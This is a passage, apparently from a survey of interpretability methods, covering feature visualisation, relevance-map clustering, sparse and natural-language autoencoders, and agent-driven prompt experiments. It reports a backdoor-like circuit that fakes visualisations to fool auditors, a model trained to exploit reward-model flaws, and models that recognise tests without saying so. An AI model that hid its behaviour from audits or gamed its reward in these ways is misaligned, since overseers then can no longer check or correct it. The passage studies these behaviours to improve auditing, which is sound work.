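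Exploration makes sense when nobody knows that there is a failure to explain, as in this case. It also helps when people have noticed something odd but can't name a possible cause, or when the available concepts don't fit, as with the many units in *Network Dissection* that matched nothing on its list. Otherwise, a direct test is usually quicker. Someone who suspects that a sentiment classifier ignores "not" can add the word to a few hundred sentences and see whether the scores change. This is a *counterfactual experiment*, which changes one thing in the input and measures the effect on behaviour, without examining any neurons.

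*The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Zednik and Boelsen, 2020) considers scientists who train a model on data and then explain the model to get ideas about the world. One example is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from patients' records. Its predictions are reliable, but they might depend on causes of disease or only on how often doctors test different patients. Attribution scores can help researchers tell which, and may also point to a factor whose relevance nobody had recognised.

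Zednik and Boelsen also discuss software that searches for changes to a model's input that would alter its prediction. In a hypothetical case, the search finds that a patient's predicted risk of diabetes falls if the patient loses weight and has no sleep apnoea. Doctors could then study whether excess weight matters mainly in people with sleep apnoea. The search alone cannot establish this, because it shows only what would alter the model's prediction, and the model may be wrong about patients. Explanations of a network can also suggest what algorithm a brain uses, as in Ji-An and colleagues' study of a monkey's choices.

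When researchers study the network itself, it no longer matters whether the network represents the world accurately. But a pattern found in a few examples may still not hold in general, and it may be an artifact of the method used to find it.

### Constructing an image for a neuron

The method in Huszár's example, which adjusts an image until it activates a neuron strongly, is called *feature visualisation*. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure, a program starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation a with respect to every pixel. It then moves each pixel a small step η in the direction that raises the activation:

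$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x a(x)$$

The program repeats this step many times. The target can also be a whole feature map, a layer or the score for a class.

This simple version mostly produces fine-grained patterns that the network responds to but people cannot interpret. These patterns seem to come partly from pooling and convolutions that skip positions, both of which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Researchers therefore add a *regulariser*, a constraint that favours more natural images. Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which also suppresses real edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can grow. Using a second model trained on real images produces the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from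 the network under study.

A single image can also mislead by showing only one of the things a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by constructing several images at once and penalising similarity between them. For one neuron, a single image with eyes and downward curves suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the hypothesis became that the neuron responded to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, which no single description fits.

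### Tuning until the pictures make sense

One objection, from an essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, is that the pictures result from two optimisations. The program adjusts the pixels to activate the neuron, and the researchers adjust the program until the pictures look intelligible, keeping a new regulariser if it makes the results easier for people to read. Intelligible pictures are therefore weak evidence that the network has learned intelligible features.

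Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for fine stripes, with pixel values (1, −1, 1, −1), and 4 for a single edge, (1, 1, −1, −1). A regulariser subtracts λ times the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels from the activation. That sum is 12 for the stripes and 4 for the edge.

| Strength of the regulariser | Stripes | Edge | Picture the method prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 5 | 4 | Stripes |
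| λ = 0.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 | Stripes |
| λ = 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | Edge |

A researcher who raises λ until the picture makes sense will report that the neuron detects edges, although it responds more strongly to stripes. That choice might be reasonable if fine stripes never occurred in photographs, but the essay points out that nobody has shown that the patterns regularisers remove are absent from photographs.

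*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) tested whether visualisations reflect how a network processes photographs. The study fed visualisations of the class units in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, back through the network. If a visualisation for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a class's visualisation were no more similar to those from photographs of that class than the activations from photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

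They also showed that a network's owner could fake the visualisations. They added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the images generated during visualisation and switches each unit's behaviour accordingly. Every unit in the last layer then had another unit's visualisation, so an outside auditor who relied on the visualisations would have learned nothing true about those units. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

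There is a mathematical reason for the weakness. Even a perfect visualisation gives only the input where a function is highest, and perhaps the one where it is lowest. Take these two functions on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$f(x) = x^{10}, \qquad g(x) = 1-(1-x)^{10}$$

The functions f and g both rise steadily from 0 to 1, so they have the same lowest and highest points. At x = 0.5, however, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity persists under fairly strong assumptions about the function, including that it is a neural network. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore but not to confirm, and always alongside other methods.

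### A feature nobody expected

Used this way, the method has led to discoveries. While cataloguing the early layers of the same network, researchers found fifteen neurons that respond when an image has fine detail on one side and little on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) says that nobody would have expected this feature beforehand. By contrast, researchers had already found curve detectors in animal brains.

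The visualisations of all fifteen showed the same contrast, so the researchers looked at photographs that activated one of the neurons strongly. Many had a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers. This suggested that the neuron might detect object boundaries. But it also responded to the text of a watermark and to brushed metal next to a shiny screen, where the detail changes without a boundary between objects.

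Next, they made artificial images in which they could vary the angle of the dividing line and the difference in detail separately. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle. This was a better test than more photographs would have been, because nothing else changed between images.

Reading the weights showed how the network builds these detectors. In the layer below, one group of neurons responds to fine textures and another to coarse ones. Each detector adds the first group's activity on one side and subtracts it on the other, and does the opposite with the second group. Of the 20 neurons in the layer above with the largest weights from the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. The network therefore seems to use a change in detail as one of several clues that an object has ended. Ablating the detectors and measuring how the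 boundary neurons respond would test this more directly than reading weights.

The researchers also found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all about 29% to 33% of the way through the network. A feature that appears at nearly the same depth in four architectures is unlikely to be an accident of one training run or one set of regularisers.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Feature visualisation examines one unit at a time. To find out what a classifier relies on across a whole dataset, someone could look at an attribution map for every image, but this takes too long for thousands of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which sorts the maps automatically:

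1. Compute a relevance map with LRP for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by *spectral clustering*, which treats each map as a point in a network of similarities.
4. Use the eigenvalues from that calculation to judge how many distinct groups there are, and show those groups to a person.

The eigenvalues can indicate how many groups the maps form. In a small example with four maps, the first two have a similarity of 1 to each other, as do the last two, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.05. In a common version of the method, the program subtracts the table of similarities from a diagonal table of each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvalues of the result are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1, and the large jump after the second indicates two groups. If every pair had a similarity of 1, the eigenvalues would be 0, 4, 4 and 4, and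 the jump after the first would indicate a single group.

The horse classifier used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image's local features, rather than a neural network. LRP has rules for both. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained the classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and compared it with a neural network that was also highly accurate. The network's relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider. Some of the Fisher-vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Nobody had reported the tag before, although the dataset was popular.

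The researchers first saw the tag in individual maps, and clustering then recovered it without using any prior information about it. Of four groups of horse maps, two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. A third group highlighted a horse with its rider, and the fourth highlighted wooden hurdles and other equestrian surroundings.

Clustering the maps revealed a pattern that the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye. The neural network accepted only square images, so a program had filled in the borders of photographs that weren't square. In pictures of aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue, and one group of maps highlighted it. When the researchers changed how the program filled the borders, the network's output for aeroplanes changed strongly.

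Both artefacts appeared at a fixed place in the image, which suits a method that compares shrunken maps position by position. A tag that appeared at a different place in each photograph would probably be harder to find this way. Any fault in the attribution method also affects the groups, so if LRP's rules hide part of what a classifier uses, sorting the LRP maps will not reveal it.

### Listing features in advance of any question

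Sparse autoencoders produce a long list of candidate features without anyone naming them. Let x be a list of D activations from a language model, or an embedding that represents a whole text. The autoencoder converts x into M features and then tries to rebuild it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

Training reduces the squared difference between x and $\hat x$. TopK keeps only the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. M can be larger than D, but K is small. Keeping K small often gives features that each match a single concept, because a text usually contains only a few of the concepts found in a whole collection. To name a feature, researchers show a language model texts that activate it strongly and texts that do not, and ask it what distinguishes the two groups.

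Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these lists are most useful for finding concepts that nobody could specify beforehand. When the concept is known, simpler methods tend to work better. In one study they review, researchers trained classifiers for 113 concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly. This makes sense because rebuilding the activations from a few features loses information. But researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a classifier for it, so classifiers don't help them find concepts they haven't thought of.

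*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) turned this idea into a method called HypotheSAEs. It starts with texts paired with outcomes, such as news headlines and their click rates. It trains an autoencoder on embeddings of the texts, then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the autoencoder's features, with a penalty set so that exactly 20 features remain. For each of these features, a language model proposes three descriptions based on ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly. The method keeps the description that best predicts which of 200 other texts activate the feature strongly.

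Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines which mention surprise or shock get more clicks. To test it, another language model reads texts not used in the search and marks whether each fits the description. A regression on these marks shows which of the 20 hypotheses predict the outcome when all are considered together. The next table gives the number that passed for each dataset. NLParam names the neurons of a small network trained to predict the outcome, BERTopic groups texts by topic, and HypoGeniC asks a language model for hypotheses directly.

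| Method | Headlines (clicks) | Restaurant reviews (rating) | US Congress speeches (party) | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Much of the advantage comes from the autoencoder, since the best version of the same procedure without one produced 30 hypotheses that passed. Running the full method on the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with 15 hours and about $70 for NLParam.

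A hypothesis can pass the test without being informative. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but one of its strongest hypotheses was that the reviewer expressed disappointment with the meal, which nearly restates the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices. For the speeches, Movva and colleagues also checked whether their findings went beyond earlier work based on characteristic phrases. After they controlled for those phrases, 28 of the 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run still predicted the speaker's party.

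They also prove a result that connects a feature to its description. Let S(Z) be the difference in the average outcome between texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, and let S(Ẑ) be the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the description. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min\big(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\, \Pr[Z=0]\big)}$$

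where precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. A predictive feature with an accurate enough description therefore gives a predictive hypothesis. In practice the guarantee is loose. The descriptions had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84. At that level δ is at least 0.16, which is as large as 14 of the 15 significant effects for headlines. The test on new texts has to carry the weight.

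These hypotheses are about headlines and speeches, not about how a network works. To study a network, a researcher can use its output as the outcome, for example whether it answered correctly. Peng and colleagues describe a study that compared two sizes of the language model OLMo 2 in roughly this way and found that the larger one handled archaic spellings in historical texts better, a difference few people would have thought to test for.

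The list of features is incomplete. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn different features, so a feature's absence from the list is weak evidence about the network. An unreliable feature does less harm when researchers use it only to suggest a hypothesis. As Peng and colleagues point out, they can then test the feature's description on the texts without the activations.

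### Findings in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues repeated the demonstration on a neural network. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences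 left out of its training.

The probe's success probably isn't due to chance alone. Even a network with random weights gives "awful" different activations from "wonderful", so averaging the activations over a sentence's words preserves some information about which words it contains. A probe can learn to predict sentiment from that information. The activations therefore carry information about sentiment, but the probe's success doesn't show that the network has learned to represent it.

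Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing each finding with what the same method finds in randomised copies of the network. This extends the idea behind the randomisation tests of saliency maps by Adebayo and colleagues to any method whose success can be expressed as a number T, such as a probe's accuracy. With B randomised networks, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

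where $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network, $T_b$ is the result for randomised network b, and # counts the networks that satisfy the condition.

They applied the test to three sets of probes, using 20 randomised networks for each. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The third set predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia. For this comparison, they randomised everything in the model except the word embeddings. Probes on the trained model clearly beat those on the randomised networks by the final layers.

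The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one random network does as well as the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the 0.05 threshold for significance. The trained BERT's advantage also grew in later layers, which suggests that more random networks or more sentences might have revealed a difference. To correct for testing BERT's 12 layers, a researcher would need at least 239 random networks.

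The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. Shuffling the sentiment labels tests whether the activations predict sentiment at all, and a BERT with random weights could pass that test because the words carry sentiment. Randomising every weight tests whether training made a difference. Randomising every weight except the trained embeddings, as in the test with place names, tests what the later layers add to them. Méloux and colleagues call the comparison a very low bar, since an explanation can pass it even when others fit equally well.

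The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders. Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders extracted apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights. This matters if someone presents the features as what a model has learned, but much less for HypotheSAEs, whose hypotheses are about the texts.

### What chance alone would produce

Exploration usually means looking at many things and reporting the few that stand out, so it helps to calculate how many would stand out by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 neurons for a link with sentiment, 20 of them have one, and the test detects a real link 80% of the time. At a threshold of 0.05, the researcher would find about 16 of the 20. About 5% of the other 980 neurons would also pass, adding 49 false findings. About three quarters of the 65 neurons found would therefore have no link with sentiment.

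A *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Movva and colleagues tested 20 hypotheses at a time, so they used 0.05/20 = 0.0025. If all 20 hypotheses were false and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 64% at the usual threshold and about 5% at the corrected one. However, real but weak effects also fail at the corrected threshold. For the 1,000 neurons, that threshold is 0.00005, and the test might miss most of the 20 real links.

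It is often better to search on one part of the data and test on another. If the researcher repeats the test at 0.05 for the 65 neurons on a new set of reviews, about 13 of the 16 real ones pass again, but only two or three of the 49 false ones do. A Bonferroni correction for 65 tests is also much less severe than one for 1,000. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) separates the two stages further by using an autoencoder trained on an outside collection of texts, so the list of features exists before anyone looks at the sample under study.

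Testing a finding on new data guards against coincidences in the old data, but not against misinterpreting the finding. The probe on the random BERT was accurate on new sentences too, and the tag in the horse photographs would still have predicted horses in new photographs from the same collection. A feature can also predict an outcome only because both depend on a third variable. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the second step of HypotheSAEs so that the researcher can name such variables and account for them when selecting features.

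These corrections also require researchers to count every comparison they made, including those they don't report. Someone who tries five regularisers, three layers and two ways of averaging has made 30 comparisons, even if the paper mentions only one. If researchers adjust a hypothesis after seeing results on new data, they need different data to test the adjusted version. In psychology, many researchers now write down the hypothesis, the data and the analysis before they look at the results, a practice called *preregistration*. Explainable Intelligent Systems notes that feature visualisation has no such custom. Jiang and Zhang had committed to a prediction about Mamba's state sink, so the poor overlap between their measures counted as a failed prediction.

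### From a bright corner to a testable claim

The horse classifier shows how to combine these checks. Some of its relevance maps highlighted a corner with no horse in it. The classifier might respond to the particular tag in that corner, to any lettering, or to the ground, since grass is common in the lower corners of horse photographs. Each explanation predicts a different effect on the "horse" score when someone edits the photograph.

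| Change to the photograph | If it uses this tag | If it uses any lettering | If it uses the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the tag on a horse photograph with matching ground | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Blank out the same area of an untagged horse photograph | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Add the tag to a photograph of a car | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| Add other lettering to a photograph of a car | Little change | Rises | Little change |

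Before making any of these changes, the researcher would choose photographs that were not used in the discovery, decide how many to use, and set how much the score must change to count. The claim about this tag fails if other lettering raises the score just as much. It also fails if removing the tag changes the score no more than blanking out the same area of an untagged photograph does.

Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse photographs, and the classifier's preference for "horse" became much weaker. The neural network's output hardly changed, so the edit had not simply made the photographs harder to recognise. They also added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, and the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These interventions are much stronger evidence than the relevance maps, because they show that both removing and adding the tag affect the classifier's output.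 They make the ground an unlikely explanation, but they fit both explanations that involve lettering. The test in the last row of the table would distinguish between those two.

The claim should also be limited to photographs with the tag. Only about a fifth of the horse photographs had it, so the classifier must recognise the rest by something else. It may use the riders and hurdles that some maps highlighted, but testing each would require its own set of edited photographs. For example, if hurdles matter, adding one to a picture of an empty field should raise the score for "horse".

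## Can interpretability tools or AI agents supply the hypotheses?

Someone had to think of possible explanations for the horse classifier's bright corner before anyone could test them. A language model might help by describing a network's activations in words that suggest an explanation, or by acting as an *agent* that proposes causes and runs its own experiments. Researchers tried both in 2026.

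### Putting an activation into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that describes activations without needing a list of concepts or a question. A *natural-language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives the activations h from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce h. Training reduces the average squared error

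$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training makes those with a small error more likely.

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*. It is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. For example, if activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average squared reconstruction error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

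The training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read a passage and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the passage's last token. This step alone gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4.

### What the descriptions suggested

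An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, before the word "vodka" had appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

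The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" native language. This could happen if someone had translated some training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples of this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the tool is most useful here, because people who begin an audit often have only vague ideas about what went wrong. The main alternative is an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In the method that *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes, researchers give the oracle a prompt containing placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary language, then add the activations under study to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders. But someone has to think of the question. An oracle asked whether the model took the user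 for a Russian might also give an answer that is merely plausible, so an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence.

The tool also did fairly well in an audit with a known answer. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. This motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditing agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they identified it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

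This is a real gain, though most audits still failed. It also depended on the choice of layer. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and autoencoders at a later layer yielded no mention of reward models. In a new audit, nobody would know which layer to read. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained documents about the supposed flaws, searching worked well by itself and the autoencoder added nothing.

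### False descriptions that reconstruct well

The descriptions contain many false statements. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details (*How robust are natural language autoencoders*). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which are true more often.

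Reconstruction can succeed even if the description is wrong. Suppose the verbaliser writes "cats" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about cats. The reconstructor can learn to swap them back, so the reconstruction error can be zero while every description is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. Conservation has the same weakness in attribution methods, since it checks the total but not the individual parts.

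Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This hardly affected the reconstruction, so the information was not in the exact wording. However, these tests would not detect the swap of cats and dogs, because it would survive translation too.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how far this can go, using the small language model Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the preparatory training. 99.3% of the finished autoencoder's claims were false, but it still explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an autoencoder that started from honest summaries. The share of true claims from the autoencoder with the honest start also fell during the reinforcement stage, from 21% to 7.6%.

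This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token explained 67% of the variance, so a high score may be weak evidence that the rest of a description is accurate. Training did remove content that was merely useless. When Claude ended every summary by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbaliser stopped producing the sentence within 100 training steps. These were small experiments on an older model, and the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims are true much more often.

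Other results also show that identifying an activation is different from describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool. The tool's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges the faithfulness of each claim separately, instead of scoring a whole description by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it.

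Some of the errors may be fixable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that fit a description, not just on a single best guess. This limited the growth of false claims in three families of models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims with extensions to the method, some of which use activations from several layers and tokens. But they found that long training can lower performance on some auditing tasks, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful tool.

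### Finding causes by editing the prompt

An agent can also look for causes without reading any activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and runs counterfactual experiments to explain it:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
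2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers for each edit, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

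One investigation began with a programming mistake. A user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which computes

$$\lfloor \mathrm{random} \times \mathrm{max} \rfloor + \mathrm{min}$$

where random is at least 0 and less than 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma said it was between 2 and 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, even though it explained each step of the calculation correctly.

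The agent's hypothesis was that the parameter names caused the mistake. When it renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The other edits made the explanation more precise.

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters: a, b | 3% |
| Rename only max: a, min | about 17% |
| Rename only min: max, offset | about 7% |
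| Rename both: range, offset | about 20% |
| Rename both: upper, lower | about 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | about 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | about 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | about 43% |

The mistake depends mainly on having two names that together suggest the limits of a range. The rest of the script makes no clear difference. The comment's small effect, about four answers out of 30, could be chance.

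The agent's written report is less reliable than its measurements. In its report, the agent rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code, but asking for bugs halved the error rate, so that idea may be partly right. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, and score their tests using only the measured effects of edits.

An investigation of this kind costs about $2. Some of the causes would be hard to find by reading what a model writes about its own reasoning. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb* and gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

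### Three tools that did not improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They showed a strong language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted an edit as effective if it had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if it had changed the rate by at most 15.

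The predictor could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives results for 1,294 edits on Gemma-3-27B. Each number is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a random effective edit than to a random ineffective one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
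|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with more or fewer calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

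The predictor did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the effective edits and 10% of the ineffective ones, usually to "no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective edits but fell from 73% to 63% on effective ones.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. Only three of the 479 effective edits had a description stating that one caused the other. Weaker clues were common, but added almost nothing to the information already available to the predictor in the conversation.

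The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma filled in a missing Twitch channel with "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would make no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. After training on tens of thousands of examples, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did about as well as Opus 4.8 on new investigations. This probably doesn't mean that they had learned to inspect themselves, because Llama-3.1-8B, when trained on data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, and the same was true with the models swapped. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations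 helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which misled strong predictors.

### Is the hard part generating hypotheses or choosing between them?

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the tools are needed to suggest causes, which a defender could argue is their purpose, rather than predicting the effect of an edit. They took four cases from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and described each behaviour without its cause. They then asked two older Claude models, both trained before that paper appeared, for their five best guesses at the cause. The table shows how often, out of ten attempts, the guesses included the cause that the tool had found.

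| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreports a calculator's result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plans a rhyme in advance | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Keeps giving an answer its own reasoning rejects | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

So both models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues expect a leading model to find a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses for almost any unexpected behaviour. If they are right, choosing between hypotheses matters more than generating them when someone already has a specific behaviour to explain.

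There are only four cases, and two of them provide little evidence about generating hypotheses. Anthropic's researchers already suspected the cause of the repeated wrong answers before they used the tool, which was that the model had memorised mathematics problems with incorrect answers. The rhyme case repeated an earlier finding about another Claude model, which the guessing models may have encountered in training. Karvonen and colleagues also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have given hints in the wording. Of the two remaining cases, calculator and language, the calculator case involved a program that gave the wrong answer to a simple sum and a model that reported the right one without mentioning the conflict. It is easy to guess that the model had done the sum itself.

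In the language case, the tool may also have helped the researchers choose which hypothesis to test. Faulty training examples are one of several plausible causes, and checking for them means searching an enormous dataset. The early, repeated mentions of Russian gave the researchers a reason to check the training data first.

Karvonen and colleagues also limited the main experiment by not letting the tools change anything inside the target model, since that could reveal the answer. This excludes testing hypotheses by intervention, one of the more promising uses of a natural-language autoencoder. For example, to test whether Opus 4.6 planned its rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, throughout the autoencoder's description of the model's activations. They reconstructed activations from both versions of the description and added the difference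 to the model's activations before it wrote the second line. About half the time, the line then ended in a new rhyme such as "mouse" or "house".

The test also included only behaviours that a change to the prompt could explain. It excluded cases where the judge found the evidence for an explanation weak, so it probably omits causes that the investigating agent failed to think of. This selection biases the test toward the conclusion that hypotheses are easy to generate.

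When a clean edit exists, researchers don't need a tool to predict its effect, because the edit is easy to run. The tools matter most where no such edit is available, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. In a test of destructive actions during coding, natural-language autoencoders found signs that the model recognised the test in 16% of cases, although it never mentioned this. The researchers could check this only indirectly, by making the prompts of eleven tests more realistic. Measured recognition fell or stayed the same in all eleven. The tools' failure to predict the effects of simple edits is a reason for caution in these harder cases, but it doesn't show that the tools fail there.

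### Models with implanted behaviours

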